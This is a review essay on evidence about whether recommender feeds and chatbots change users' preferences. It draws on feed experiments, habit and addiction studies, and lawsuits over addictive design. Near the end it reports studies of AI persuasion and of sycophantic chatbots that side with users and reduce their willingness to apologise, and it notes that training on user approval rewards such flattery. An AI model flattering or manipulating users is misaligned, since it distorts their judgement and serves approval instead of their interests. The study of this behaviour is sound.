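The experiments that come closest to measuring taste ask people to rate something they have just watched or heard. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues review several of their own in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*. Participants saw a star rating that a recommender had supposedly predicted for them, then watched a TV show or listened to a song, and then gave their own rating. When the researchers raised or lowered the prediction by one star, on a scale of one to five, participants' own ratings moved about 0.35 stars in the same direction, on average. The effect appeared with films, TV shows, songs and jokes, whether the researchers altered the predictions of a working recommender or made the numbers up.

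In another set of experiments, participants could buy songs by naming a price of up to 99 cents. Raising the displayed prediction by one star increased what they were willing to pay by almost 20 per cent, even when they had to sample the song before naming a price. Carelessness is a less likely explanation for this result because a careless offer, unlike a careless star rating, could cost the participant money.

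A higher prediction might lead a listener to expect more from a song, as the advertisement led Stigler and Becker's shopper to expect more from the jacket. But expectations should matter less once she has heard it. Adomavicius and colleagues list several other explanations. The prediction may have made her enjoy the song more. She may trust the recommender and treat its prediction as a hint about the right answer. Or she may be unsure how many stars match her enjoyment, and start from the number on the screen. The bias was larger when the prediction and the response used the same format, which suggests that at least part of it comes from how people report their enjoyment. Only a change in enjoyment would look like a change in taste, and even that might be limited to that song and that afternoon. When Adomavicius and colleagues wrote their review, little research had tested whether the effect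 lasted even a day.

The effect also seems to depend on seeing a number. When participants saw a list of top recommendations without ratings, their later judgements showed no discernible bias. Ruth's feed is more like that list, because the platform shows her a car-park clip without a predicted rating. The experiments therefore apply better to shops and film sites that display scores, even if those scores are not personal predictions. In an experiment with jokes, other users' average ratings biased participants about as much as personal predictions did, and showing both together did not increase the effect. The researchers also tested seven ways of displaying predictions, and found that graphical displays reduced the bias compared with numbers but none of the seven removed it.

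A wrong prediction can seem more accurate than it was because it influences the rating it is checked against. Suppose Ruth would rate a film 3 stars on her own, but the platform shows her a prediction of 4 and she rates it 3.35. The prediction seems to have been off by 0.65 stars when it was really off by 1. If the platform then predicts 3.35 for a similar film, she will rate that one about 3.12, and the next about 3.04. In this simple case the error dies out, because each rating passes on only about a third of it. It would persist if something kept renewing it, such as a seller who had found a way to inflate the predictions.

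### Switching a feed's algorithm on and off

Several large experiments on social media feeds have measured political opinions. These include preferences, such as wanting the government to deal with immigration before healthcare, but also beliefs, such as thinking that prosecutors are trying to stop a candidate's campaign.

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to run experiments on Facebook and Instagram. The results are evidence that feeds change what people see, but not that they change attitudes. Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. According to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), this substantially altered the political content that people saw and reduced their engagement, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation. *Like-minded sources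 on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) examined posts from sources that share a user's politics and didn't find a polarising effect either. Guess's group also reported that reshared posts increased the amount of political news in people's feeds without detectably affecting their beliefs or opinions.

Gauthier and colleagues suspected that switching an algorithm off was the wrong way to test its effects, because if it had already changed people's opinions or the accounts they follow, removing it might not change them back. In 2023, users of X (formerly Twitter) could choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so the researchers could test switching the algorithm both on and off without the company's help. They randomly assigned active American users to one feed or the other for about seven weeks, paid them to stay on it, and surveyed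 the 4,965 who remained at the end. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one.

Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved political opinions in a conservative direction. An index of all the questions about policy and current events shifted by 0.12 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Of those who switched, 25.2 per cent regarded the criminal investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed. The switchers were also 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. The algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people identified with or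 on hostility towards the opposing party (affective polarisation).

Switching the algorithm off changed the same index by only 0.017 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. This part of the experiment included three times as many people as the other, so it would probably have detected a reversal as large as the original shift.

These results don't establish that the algorithm's influence survives its removal, because the researchers did not switch the same people on and then off. Those who switched off had chosen the algorithmic feed or never changed the default, and the algorithm may not have influenced them much to begin with. People who had been using the chronological feed were older and more educated, and more of them used X for news. Gauthier and colleagues found the same asymmetry after adjusting for such differences, but they acknowledge that the groups may also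 have differed in ways they couldn't measure, such as how much control people want over what they see.

The researchers mainly explain the asymmetry by the accounts each person follows. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of political activists. If these people had then used a chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never switched, an increase of 60 per cent. Someone who turns the algorithm off still follows those accounts, and so keeps seeing their posts.

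If this is right, part of the algorithm's lasting effect is a change in the options users see. Users chose to follow the accounts, but perhaps only because they discovered them through the algorithm. To find out whether users' opinions would last without the accounts, researchers would have to remove both the accounts and the algorithm, then measure opinions again later. The experiment shows that attitudes and exposure changed, but it remains uncertain how far either change reflects a change in what people want to read.

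The same mechanism could explain why the Meta experiment found no effect, since the people in it had already been using algorithmic feeds. Gauthier and colleagues add that one experiment in which people stopped using Facebook altogether did reduce polarisation. But they did not test their explanation on Facebook, whose algorithm may never have had much political effect. Other companies' algorithms might not favour the same content as X's, which showed about 20 per cent more conservative posts and 58 per cent fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed did. The shift in opinions seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

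### Changing what a feed contains

An algorithmic feed differs from a chronological one in many ways, so comparing the two can't show which posts matter. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the ranking of one kind of post. They asked people to install a browser extension that intercepted their X feed and sent it to a language model, which checked posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for political violence. If a political post expressed at least four of them, the software could move it down the feed or add similar posts from other participants' feeds.

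The study lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and the software altered the feeds on the last seven. Of the 1,256 people who completed it, 727 took part in an experiment that reduced hostile posts and 529 in one that increased them, each with its own control group. The day after the study ended, participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Fewer hostile posts made ratings 2.11 degrees warmer, and more hostile posts made them 2.48 degrees colder. Each confidence interval came close to including zero, but the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted, which is reassuring.

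Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect with about three years of change in American attitudes. That makes two degrees sound like a lot, but we don't know whether the effect of a week's feed can last as a gradual change over three years does. The participants' emotions suggest that it may not. They reported less anger and sadness while scrolling through the gentler feed and more while scrolling through the harsher one, but neither difference was statistically significant by the final survey. The change in feelings towards the other party did last until the next day, and the researchers did not track it any further.

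This result fits with Gauthier and colleagues' finding that X's algorithm had no effect on affective polarisation. The extension removed about 91 per cent of the hostile posts from people's feeds, a much more concentrated change than switching between X's two feeds. The result shows that ranking can alter how people feel about their opponents, at least briefly. It doesn't show that people's desire for hostile content changed, and the changes to the feed had no significant effect on how often they visited, reposted or liked.

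Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested video recommendations in four experiments with 8,883 participants in total, using a website they built to resemble YouTube. In the first three experiments, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations, for up to five videos. A "balanced" system recommended two videos from each side of the debate, while a "slanted" one recommended three from the same side as the video they had just watched and one from the other side. Participants answered questions about their opinions a week before the viewing session and again immediately after it. The session took 23 minutes on average.

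With the slanted system, liberals chose 6 percentage points more liberal videos than with the balanced system, and conservatives chose 12 points fewer. Liu and colleagues calculate that random clicking would have produced a difference of about 12 points, because the slanted system offered more videos from one side. The change in viewing is therefore not evidence that anyone's taste had changed.

Opinions hardly moved. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the slanted system in one of the two minimum-wage experiments made conservatives 0.03 more conservative, and it made moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. Neither effect appeared in the other minimum-wage experiment or in the one on gun control. Among moderates who used the slanted system, those who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those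 who started with a liberal one, so the videos themselves could persuade people. This suggests that the researchers' questions were sensitive enough to detect persuasion.

The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", the idea that recommendations lead viewers towards more and more extreme videos. Liu and colleagues showed people a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed about the same. Whether the videos became more extreme made no detectable difference to viewers' opinions. The researchers also found that the real YouTube recommendations they had collected did not become more extreme from one video to the next. But they collected these without a user's viewing history, so recommendations tailored to a particular person may follow a different pattern.

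### Why weeks say little about years

These experiments can miss small effects that would add up over a longer period. Liu and colleagues' first three could reliably detect shifts as small as 0.02 to 0.04 on the opinion scale, depending on the study. Suppose an evening of slanted videos shifts Ruth's opinions by 0.001. The experiments would almost certainly miss that shift, but after 300 evenings with no fading, her opinions would have moved by 0.3, almost a third of the scale. Detecting a shift of 0.001 instead of 0.02 would take 400 times as many participants, because sampling error shrinks with the square root of their number, and Liu and colleagues already had difficulty recruiting enough people.

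Small effects do not always add up, though. If 5 per cent of Ruth's accumulated shift fades between one evening and the next, it will level off at

0.001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.02

no matter how many years she keeps watching. The long-run effect thus depends as much on how quickly each shift fades as on how large it is, and an experiment that ends when the videos do can't measure fading.

The average effect can also be small when a few people change a lot. If one viewer in a hundred moved by 0.5 and nobody else moved, the average would be 0.005, again too small for these experiments to detect. Most participants had probably used such platforms for years, so any large effect may have happened before the experiments began. Some attitudes may also be slow to change. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the X researchers works, suggests in its summary of that study that political identities may take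 much longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

Even a very long experiment of this kind would miss any effect the algorithm has on which videos get made. Video makers respond to what a platform rewards, so an algorithm that favours arguments may lead them to film more arguments, which the control group can then watch too. Liu and colleagues held the supply of videos largely fixed, as experiments that compare individual users generally must, so they could not measure this effect.

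None of this supports the claim that recommendations quickly radicalise ordinary viewers. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote that YouTube "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". If a slanted feed could greatly change a typical viewer's views in one evening, Liu and colleagues should have found that effect. Their sessions were short compared with a year on YouTube, but longer than those in most persuasion research. In the experiments they reviewed from one leading journal, the median exposure was 101 seconds, and many of those experiments found strong effects. In the gun-control experiment, the confidence interval for conservatives excluded an average shift of more than 0.04, which is the shift that would result if 16 per cent of them moved one step along the five-point scale on every question.

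The longer experiments are evidence against small effects that build up quickly. If each day on X's algorithmic feed moved a person's opinions by 0.02 standard deviations and nothing faded, a daily user would move by about one standard deviation in seven weeks. Gauthier and colleagues found an average shift of 0.12 standard deviations on current issues and close to zero on partisanship. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment by other researchers that increased how much balanced news more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users watched and detected no effect on their attitudes. Feeds may still transform people over several years, but showing that would require evidence covering several years.

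### Twenty years of book ratings

Online shopping records cover long periods, but without random assignment it is hard to tell what caused a change. Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, analysed Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 to find out whether the company's recommender had made it harder for people to change their preferences. He used Barrier-to-Exit, which is meant to measure how much effort a user must make before a system registers that her preferences have changed. Rakova and Chowdhury (2019) developed the measure in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*, using data from the film-recommendation site MovieLens.

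The measure starts with a score for each category of book in each period:

score = (relevance of book 1 × its rating) + (relevance of book 2 × its rating) + …

Relevance runs from 0 to 1. If Ruth gives two thrillers 5 and 4 stars, and gives 5 stars to a cookbook with a relevance of 0.1 to thrillers, her thriller score is 5 + 4 + 0.5 = 9.5. Her normal range extends two standard deviations above and below her recent average. If her score rises above this range and later drops below it, she counts as having changed her preference, and her Barrier-to-Exit is the sum of the scores in between. If those scores were 9, 7 and 4, her Barrier-to-Exit would be 20.

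Rystrøm began with about 51 million ratings from some 15 million users. He kept those who had rated more than 20 books, and about 51,000 of them had changed preferences by this definition. After he adjusted for how many books they had rated along the way, their Barrier-to-Exit rose by about 1.8 per cent a year, or 43 per cent over the two decades.

The trend is statistically clear, but Rystrøm says it is not a "smoking gun" for manipulation. Ratings are only a small part of what Amazon's recommender uses, and purchases and browsing probably matter more. The dataset did not record how relevant each book was to each category, so he had to estimate this from how often categories appeared together. The early years had few observations, which makes a long-term trend harder to estimate. He also studied unusually active reviewers, and warns against generalising from them to all Amazon customers.

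The measure is also weak as evidence about preferences because it adds up ratings. Two thrillers with 3 stars each count for more than one with 5, so several mediocre thrillers in a month can look like a stronger preference than a single book that Ruth loved. The measure also leaves out everyone who never moved away from a category, and if recommendations do trap people, these are the people most firmly trapped. Even for those who did move, a high barrier could mean that Amazon kept drawing them back to thrillers, or that they lost interest in the genre gradually, as people often do.

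Rystrøm also had no comparison group of similar customers who received no recommendations. Amazon gained many customers over those twenty years, and any change in who reviewed books or what they reviewed could have affected the trend. Without a comparison group, a trend can misleadingly appear to be caused by the recommender, as an earlier study of MovieLens that he describes shows. The films that users encountered became slightly less diverse over time, but the decline was smaller among users who followed the recommendations than among those who didn't.

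## Does the time people spend on a product show that they want it?

The time people spend on a product is some evidence that they want it, but it can mislead. People may use an app for longer because it has become a habit, because they don't stop when they meant to, or because all their friends are on it. They can then use the product more without valuing it more, and some may wish it did not exist. Platforms rely on engagement partly because it is easy to measure, according to the researcher Ziv Epstein (Stanford University, 2026).

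### Habits and lapses of self-control

In the standard economic model of habit, past use makes present use more appealing. Each hour of use adds to a stock that fades over time, and the larger the stock, the more a person wants to use the product. This is close to Stigler and Becker's idea that listening to music builds up a capacity to enjoy it. Suppose that Ruth's daily viewing in minutes is

60 + 0.4 × stock

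and that each night the new stock is half the sum of the old stock and that day's minutes. Her viewing settles at 100 minutes a day, of which 40 come from habit. If she loses her phone for long enough to bring the stock down to zero, she will watch for 60 minutes on the day she gets it back, 72 on the next day and about 80 on the day after that.

A person has a lapse of self-control when she uses more of something than she would have chosen in advance, as when Ruth decides at breakfast to watch for an hour and is still watching at midnight. This differs from a habit, which changes how much she wants to watch from one day to the next. Either can occur without the other. For example, someone who practises the piano every day has a habit but may have no wish to practise less.

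*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) defines addiction as the combination of habit formation and self-control problems, because each lapse also strengthens the habit. If temptation adds 12 minutes a day to Ruth's viewing, those minutes also strengthen her habit, and her viewing settles at 120 minutes a day instead of the 112 it would reach if they didn't.

### A user with two systems

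Viewing time can mislead a platform even if the user's tastes never change and the platform aims only to improve her welfare. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show this with a model in which an impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2" share control of the user's behavior. If an item appeals to system 1, she automatically moves on to the next item. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to leave. System 2 also decides whether to open the app, taking into account how much time system 1 is likely to waste.

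The model has four quantities. An item is worth v on average while the user is still interested, and W is what she would gain by spending the same time elsewhere. After each item she remains interested with probability q, and each item hooks system 1 with probability p. As long as she uses the app at all, the averages for one visit are

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

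The first term in each line covers the items she views while interested. The second covers the items she views after she has had enough. She gains nothing from these and loses W on each.

Suppose a clip is worth 2 points to Ruth and the alternative is worth 1. If q is 0.9, her interest lasts for ten clips on average. If p is 0.5, she watches one extra clip. The visit lasts 11 clips and is worth 10 − 1 = 9 points to her. The platform then tries two changes.

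| Feed | p | q | Clips per visit | Net value to Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 9 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 6 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.5 | 0.923 | 14 | 12 |

Both changes lengthen her visits by three clips, so a platform that measures only their length can't tell which change made her worse off. If it keeps raising p, her visits lengthen until p reaches about 0.909, when she watches 20 clips and gets no net value from the visit. If p rises any further, she stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a platform changes only p, the longest visits have exactly zero net value for the user. They suggest this could explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

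Content that is hard to stop watching is not always worse for the user. If the clips in the second feed were worth 2.5 points each, the visit would be worth 11 points to Ruth, more than a visit to the original feed. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such cases to serving food. A host who refills a salad bowl because guests keep emptying it is probably doing them a favour, but a host who does the same with a bowl of crisps may not be.

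The model shows what could happen, but not how often it does. It also assumes that system 2's preferences are the user's real ones and that she can accurately predict what a visit will be worth.

### Paying people to use their phones less

Allcott and colleagues tested for both habit and self-control problems in 2020. They recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads and asked them to install an app that recorded their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, so it counted some time spent outside social media.

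For three weeks, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent, compared with the control group. The group still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments ended, and for 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that.

The habit model predicts this gradual return. Most of the feed experiments could not measure how quickly an effect fades, but here the difference shrank by more than a third from one three-week period to the next. If it kept shrinking at that rate, it would be under 5 minutes a day six weeks later. The result does not prove that people's tastes changed, because some may have found better ways to spend an evening, or deleted an app and not reinstalled it.

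Participants accurately predicted that they would use the apps less after the payments ended. They learned about the payments three weeks in advance, so anyone who took habit into account had a reason to cut back early, to make it easier to earn the money later. But their early reduction was only 12 per cent of what the researchers' model predicts for people who fully take habit into account. Participants therefore foresaw the consequences when asked but mostly didn't act on them, which is a problem for Stigler and Becker's treatment of addiction, where a user who foresees the consequences is better off if nobody stops him.

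To measure self-control problems, the researchers let another randomly chosen group set daily time limits for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases people could not override it immediately. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78 per cent set limits that restricted their use and kept using them into the final weeks of the experiment. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the limits. People who were using their phones exactly as much as they wanted would have had little reason to pay for this.

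Some participants may have set limits to please the researchers, who had walked them through the process and encouraged them to match the limits to their ideal screen time. Allcott and colleagues think the feature would have had a smaller effect without this help. But a wish to please seems less likely to explain why people kept their limits for 12 weeks.

Allcott and colleagues used these results to estimate an economic model, and they attribute 31 per cent of use, or 48 minutes a day, to self-control problems. This is more than double the 22 minutes that the limits saved, because the model includes the long-run effect of lapses on habit. The estimate therefore depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how they affect demand. The participants were also volunteers who did not represent American adults, although the estimate rose when the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble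 the population more closely.

People differ widely around this average. In a later policy brief, *Digital addiction* (2026), the same researchers estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. They also note that short-form video has become much more popular since 2020, which could have changed how addictive the apps are.

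Even people who use an app too much may gain a lot from it. The brief estimates that self-control problems cost American social media users about $20 billion a year in lost welfare. But it also cites estimates that individual platforms give Americans from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year in consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. If these figures are roughly right, most users would lose more by giving up a platform than they lose by overusing it.

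### Using a platform and wishing it did not exist

Standard estimates of consumer surplus take everyone else's use of a platform as given, which can make the platform look better for its users than it is. Suppose a student would want £40 to leave TikTok for a month while her friends stayed, because she would miss their jokes and feel left out. She might also pay £20 for everyone, herself included, to leave. Her daily use and the £40 both suggest that she benefits from TikTok. But part of the £40 is compensation for being the only one without TikTok, which is unpleasant because TikTok is popular.

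Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this idea in experiments with college students, using real incentives. By the standard measure, TikTok and Instagram made the students better off. Once the researchers accounted for the harm to people who don't use the platforms, the estimate became negative. They call this a "product market trap", in which active users would prefer that the platform didn't exist.

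The student in the example has no self-control problem. She may be right to join TikTok given that her friends are on it, and a time limit would not help her. We can't tell from her behaviour whether she wants TikTok to exist, because she can only choose whether to use it herself. The evidence comes from college students, whose social lives may depend on these two platforms more than other people's do, so the result may not apply to someone like Ruth, who watches strangers alone.

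### Asking users about each post

A more direct test is to ask people whether they want what engagement-based ranking shows them. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They showed each person both sets in random order and asked, for every tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

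People rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Those political tweets also expressed much more anger. Yet Twitter's own randomised tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than with a chronological feed.

Milli and colleagues built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person had rated highest. It contained less anger and less hostility between political camps than the algorithm's feed. But most of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. A feed based on stated preferences may give people more of what they already agree with. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them selected by the algorithm, so a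 platform with millions of posts might be able to avoid this.

The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they rated tweets one at a time in a survey, which is not how people normally read a feed.

### Why more data on behaviour does not settle the question

However much data a platform has on Ruth's behaviour, it can't work out from that alone both what she wants and where she makes mistakes. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person as a combination of a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and may do so badly. Observers see only the actions, and many different combinations produce the same ones.

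Suppose Ruth watches clips until one in the morning. She may want exactly that and be perfectly rational, she may want the opposite and always act against what she wants, or she may want nothing and act purely by reflex. Each account can be made to fit everything she has done and would do in any situation, so further observation can't rule any of them out.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists often do with this kind of problem, does not help here. The three strange accounts are almost as simple as any explanation can be, because each needs only a description of Ruth's behaviour and a short rule. The believable account, in which she enjoys some clips and stays up too late for others, is probably more complicated, because it has to specify both her wants and her particular weaknesses.

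To get any further, a researcher has to assume something about what counts as a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that system 2's preferences are the real ones, and Allcott and colleagues give priority to what people would choose in advance. Both assumptions are reasonable, but viewing data can't confirm them. Asking Ruth helps only if the researcher also assumes something about how honest her answers are and how well she knows herself.

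*Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) argues that most research on recommender systems has never worked out these assumptions. Researchers usually justify recommenders by saying that the systems estimate people's preferences and help satisfy them, which is supposed to make people better off. Khosrowi and Beck object that the field has no coherent account of how choices, preferences and welfare are related, and relies on economic theories that behavioural scientists and philosophers have since undermined. If they are right, recommenders may still do people a great deal of good, but a rise in clicks can't establish this without an argument about which preferences matter for welfare.

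### The platforms' reply

Platforms can reply that people keep coming back by choice. Kleinberg and colleagues' model partly supports this reply, because in it the reflective system decides whether to open the app. Under that model, a return visit is better evidence of value than a long visit. Twitter's users could also switch to a chronological feed if they disliked the algorithm.

However, people do not always open an app deliberately. Over 70 per cent of participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment said they often or always checked their phones as soon as they woke up, which looks more like a habit than a decision. A student who returns to TikTok every day because her friends are there may also wish that she and her friends could all leave.

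Platforms also point out that they don't rank by engagement alone. YouTube, for example, has said that it asks some viewers to rate videos they have watched, and trains a model to predict how other viewers would answer. Such surveys could help a platform distinguish the two longer feeds in the table, since Ruth would probably give lower ratings to clips she had watched only because she couldn't stop. But according to Milli and colleagues, platforms rarely observe stated preferences, so engagement is still the main target for ranking. Surveys also have trouble detecting changes in taste. If Ruth has come to enjoy car-park arguments because she has watched them for a year, she will truthfully report in December that she is satisfied.

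### Legal action on addictive design

Regulators and courts have begun to treat heavy use as a possible sign of harm. On 6 February 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design breached the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system. The Commission wanted TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective screen-time breaks and adapt its recommender, Computer Weekly reported in *European Commission: TikTok's addictive design breaches EU law*. It considered TikTok's time-management tools too easy to dismiss. The limits that Allcott and colleagues tested were harder to get around, which may be one reason they worked.

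TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". It can respond before the Commission decides. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. According to TRT World's *EU asks TikTok to change 'addictive design', Snapchat next on radar*, a Commission spokesman said that 7 per cent of children aged 12 to 15 spent four to five hours a day on the app. That figure is alarming, but time alone can't show whether people use the app compulsively or enjoy it.

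The Commission added preliminary findings on the protection of minors in July and on "rabbit holes" on 6 November. It says in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* that the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, which can harm people when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the Commission accuses TikTok of failing to assess this risk properly or take effective measures against it. The rabbit-hole findings were still preliminary on 16 November, when Dittmer (2026) called for binding rules on design in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*

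On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that the jury found both companies negligent in designing their products and failing to warn users. The jury awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and held Meta responsible for 70 per cent. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

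The jurors considered features such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. They had to ignore the content Kaley saw because American law generally protects platforms from liability for what users post. Meta blamed her turbulent home life. YouTube argued that she had spent an average of only one minute a day on its short videos, according to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*. Her lawyers needed to prove only that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her harm, so the verdict does not establish how these features affect users in general. Allcott and colleagues studied adults, so their results do not settle the question for children either.

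The legal scholar Erwin Chemerinsky thinks the case should never have reached a jury. He told the Los Angeles Times that all media try to keep people coming back (*Instagram, YouTube found liable in lawsuit alleging they were designed to addict kids*, 2026). This is a fair objection to punishing a company merely for making something people use a lot. It is a weaker objection to a rule against features that keep people watching after they want to stop, although a court would need evidence like Allcott and colleagues' to distinguish those features from ones people use a lot because they want to.

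The verdict is not final. The judge refused to overturn it in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and both companies were appealing by mid-July (NewsRadio WFLA, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026). Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending. Another trial against Meta began in August, and Hutchinson reported that the company could face damages of as much as $1 trillion (*Will Meta be found guilty of driving social media addiction?*, 2026).

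## Do chatbots and AI companions change what their users want?

A chatbot can influence people in ways that a recommender can't. Ruth's video platform chooses among clips that other people have made, and can respond only after she watches or skips one. A chatbot writes its own replies, so it can tailor an argument or a compliment to her, and change its approach as soon as she objects. Tomašev and colleagues think personalised assistants pose a different kind of risk from recommenders because they generate information and put it in context, and may also act on the user's behalf.

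Some people also use chatbots for company. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In the survey, 33 per cent said they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4 per cent said they did so daily. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT were much more common for this than apps designed for companionship.

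### Changing a belief, an act or a preference

Suppose a chatbot tells Ruth that a charity can vaccinate a child for less than she had thought, and she gives the charity £10. The chatbot has changed one of her beliefs and prompted her to act, but she may care about children's health as much as before.

Experiments on persuasion mostly measure beliefs and actions, not preferences. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, in which AI systems were more persuasive than laypeople, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and champion debaters. AI did better even when the experts chose their own issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could earn £1,000 bonuses. In the final experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising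 real donations to Save the Children.

A donation costs money, so it is better evidence of influence than a survey answer, but it isn't evidence of a new preference. The AI systems seem to have been more persuasive mainly because they supplied more information faster, since coached experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. If so, many of the people it persuaded may have kept the same goals and changed their beliefs, like Stigler and Becker's jacket buyer. Some donors may also have given because refusing felt awkward.

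Changes in belief can also last. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello and others in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures both beliefs and behaviour, in experiments on public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India. It also separates how often a model uses manipulative tactics from how well they work. This distinction is useful because a model could use such tactics often without changing people's minds, or could change their minds with good arguments instead.

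### Advice that takes the user's side

Chatbots can also influence how people judge their own behaviour. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery, on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of cases on average.

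The researchers then tested how such advice affects people. They asked 800 Americans to recall a real conflict and discuss it for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the endorsing chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than the others. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise try to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two experiments with imaginary conflicts, which involved another 1,605 people. In one of these, the researchers told some participants that the advice came from a person and others that it came from an AI, but this did not significantly change its effect on their judgements.

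None of the experiments had a neutral chatbot for comparison, because people often took "neutral" replies as agreement. Part of the 1.04-point difference may come from the disapproving chatbot making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues also measured a judgement and an intention just after a single exchange, and neither is a preference in the sense that matters here. Someone who has decided she was right has less reason to apologise, even if she values the friendship as much as before.

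In the live conversations, participants rated the endorsing chatbot's replies about 9 per cent higher in quality and said they were 13 per cent more likely to return to it with similar questions. They may have liked agreement all along, so this doesn't show that the chatbot changed their taste in advice. It still matters for how companies train chatbots, because a system trained on users' approval will tend to give them whatever they approve of.

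### Training on approval

Developers have usually trained chatbots on ratings from paid annotators, but a thumbs-up button lets them collect ratings from users for free. A chatbot generally has no information about the annotator who will rate it, so it can learn only what pleases annotators on average. Users, by contrast, reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, so a chatbot trained on their ratings can learn to treat different people differently.

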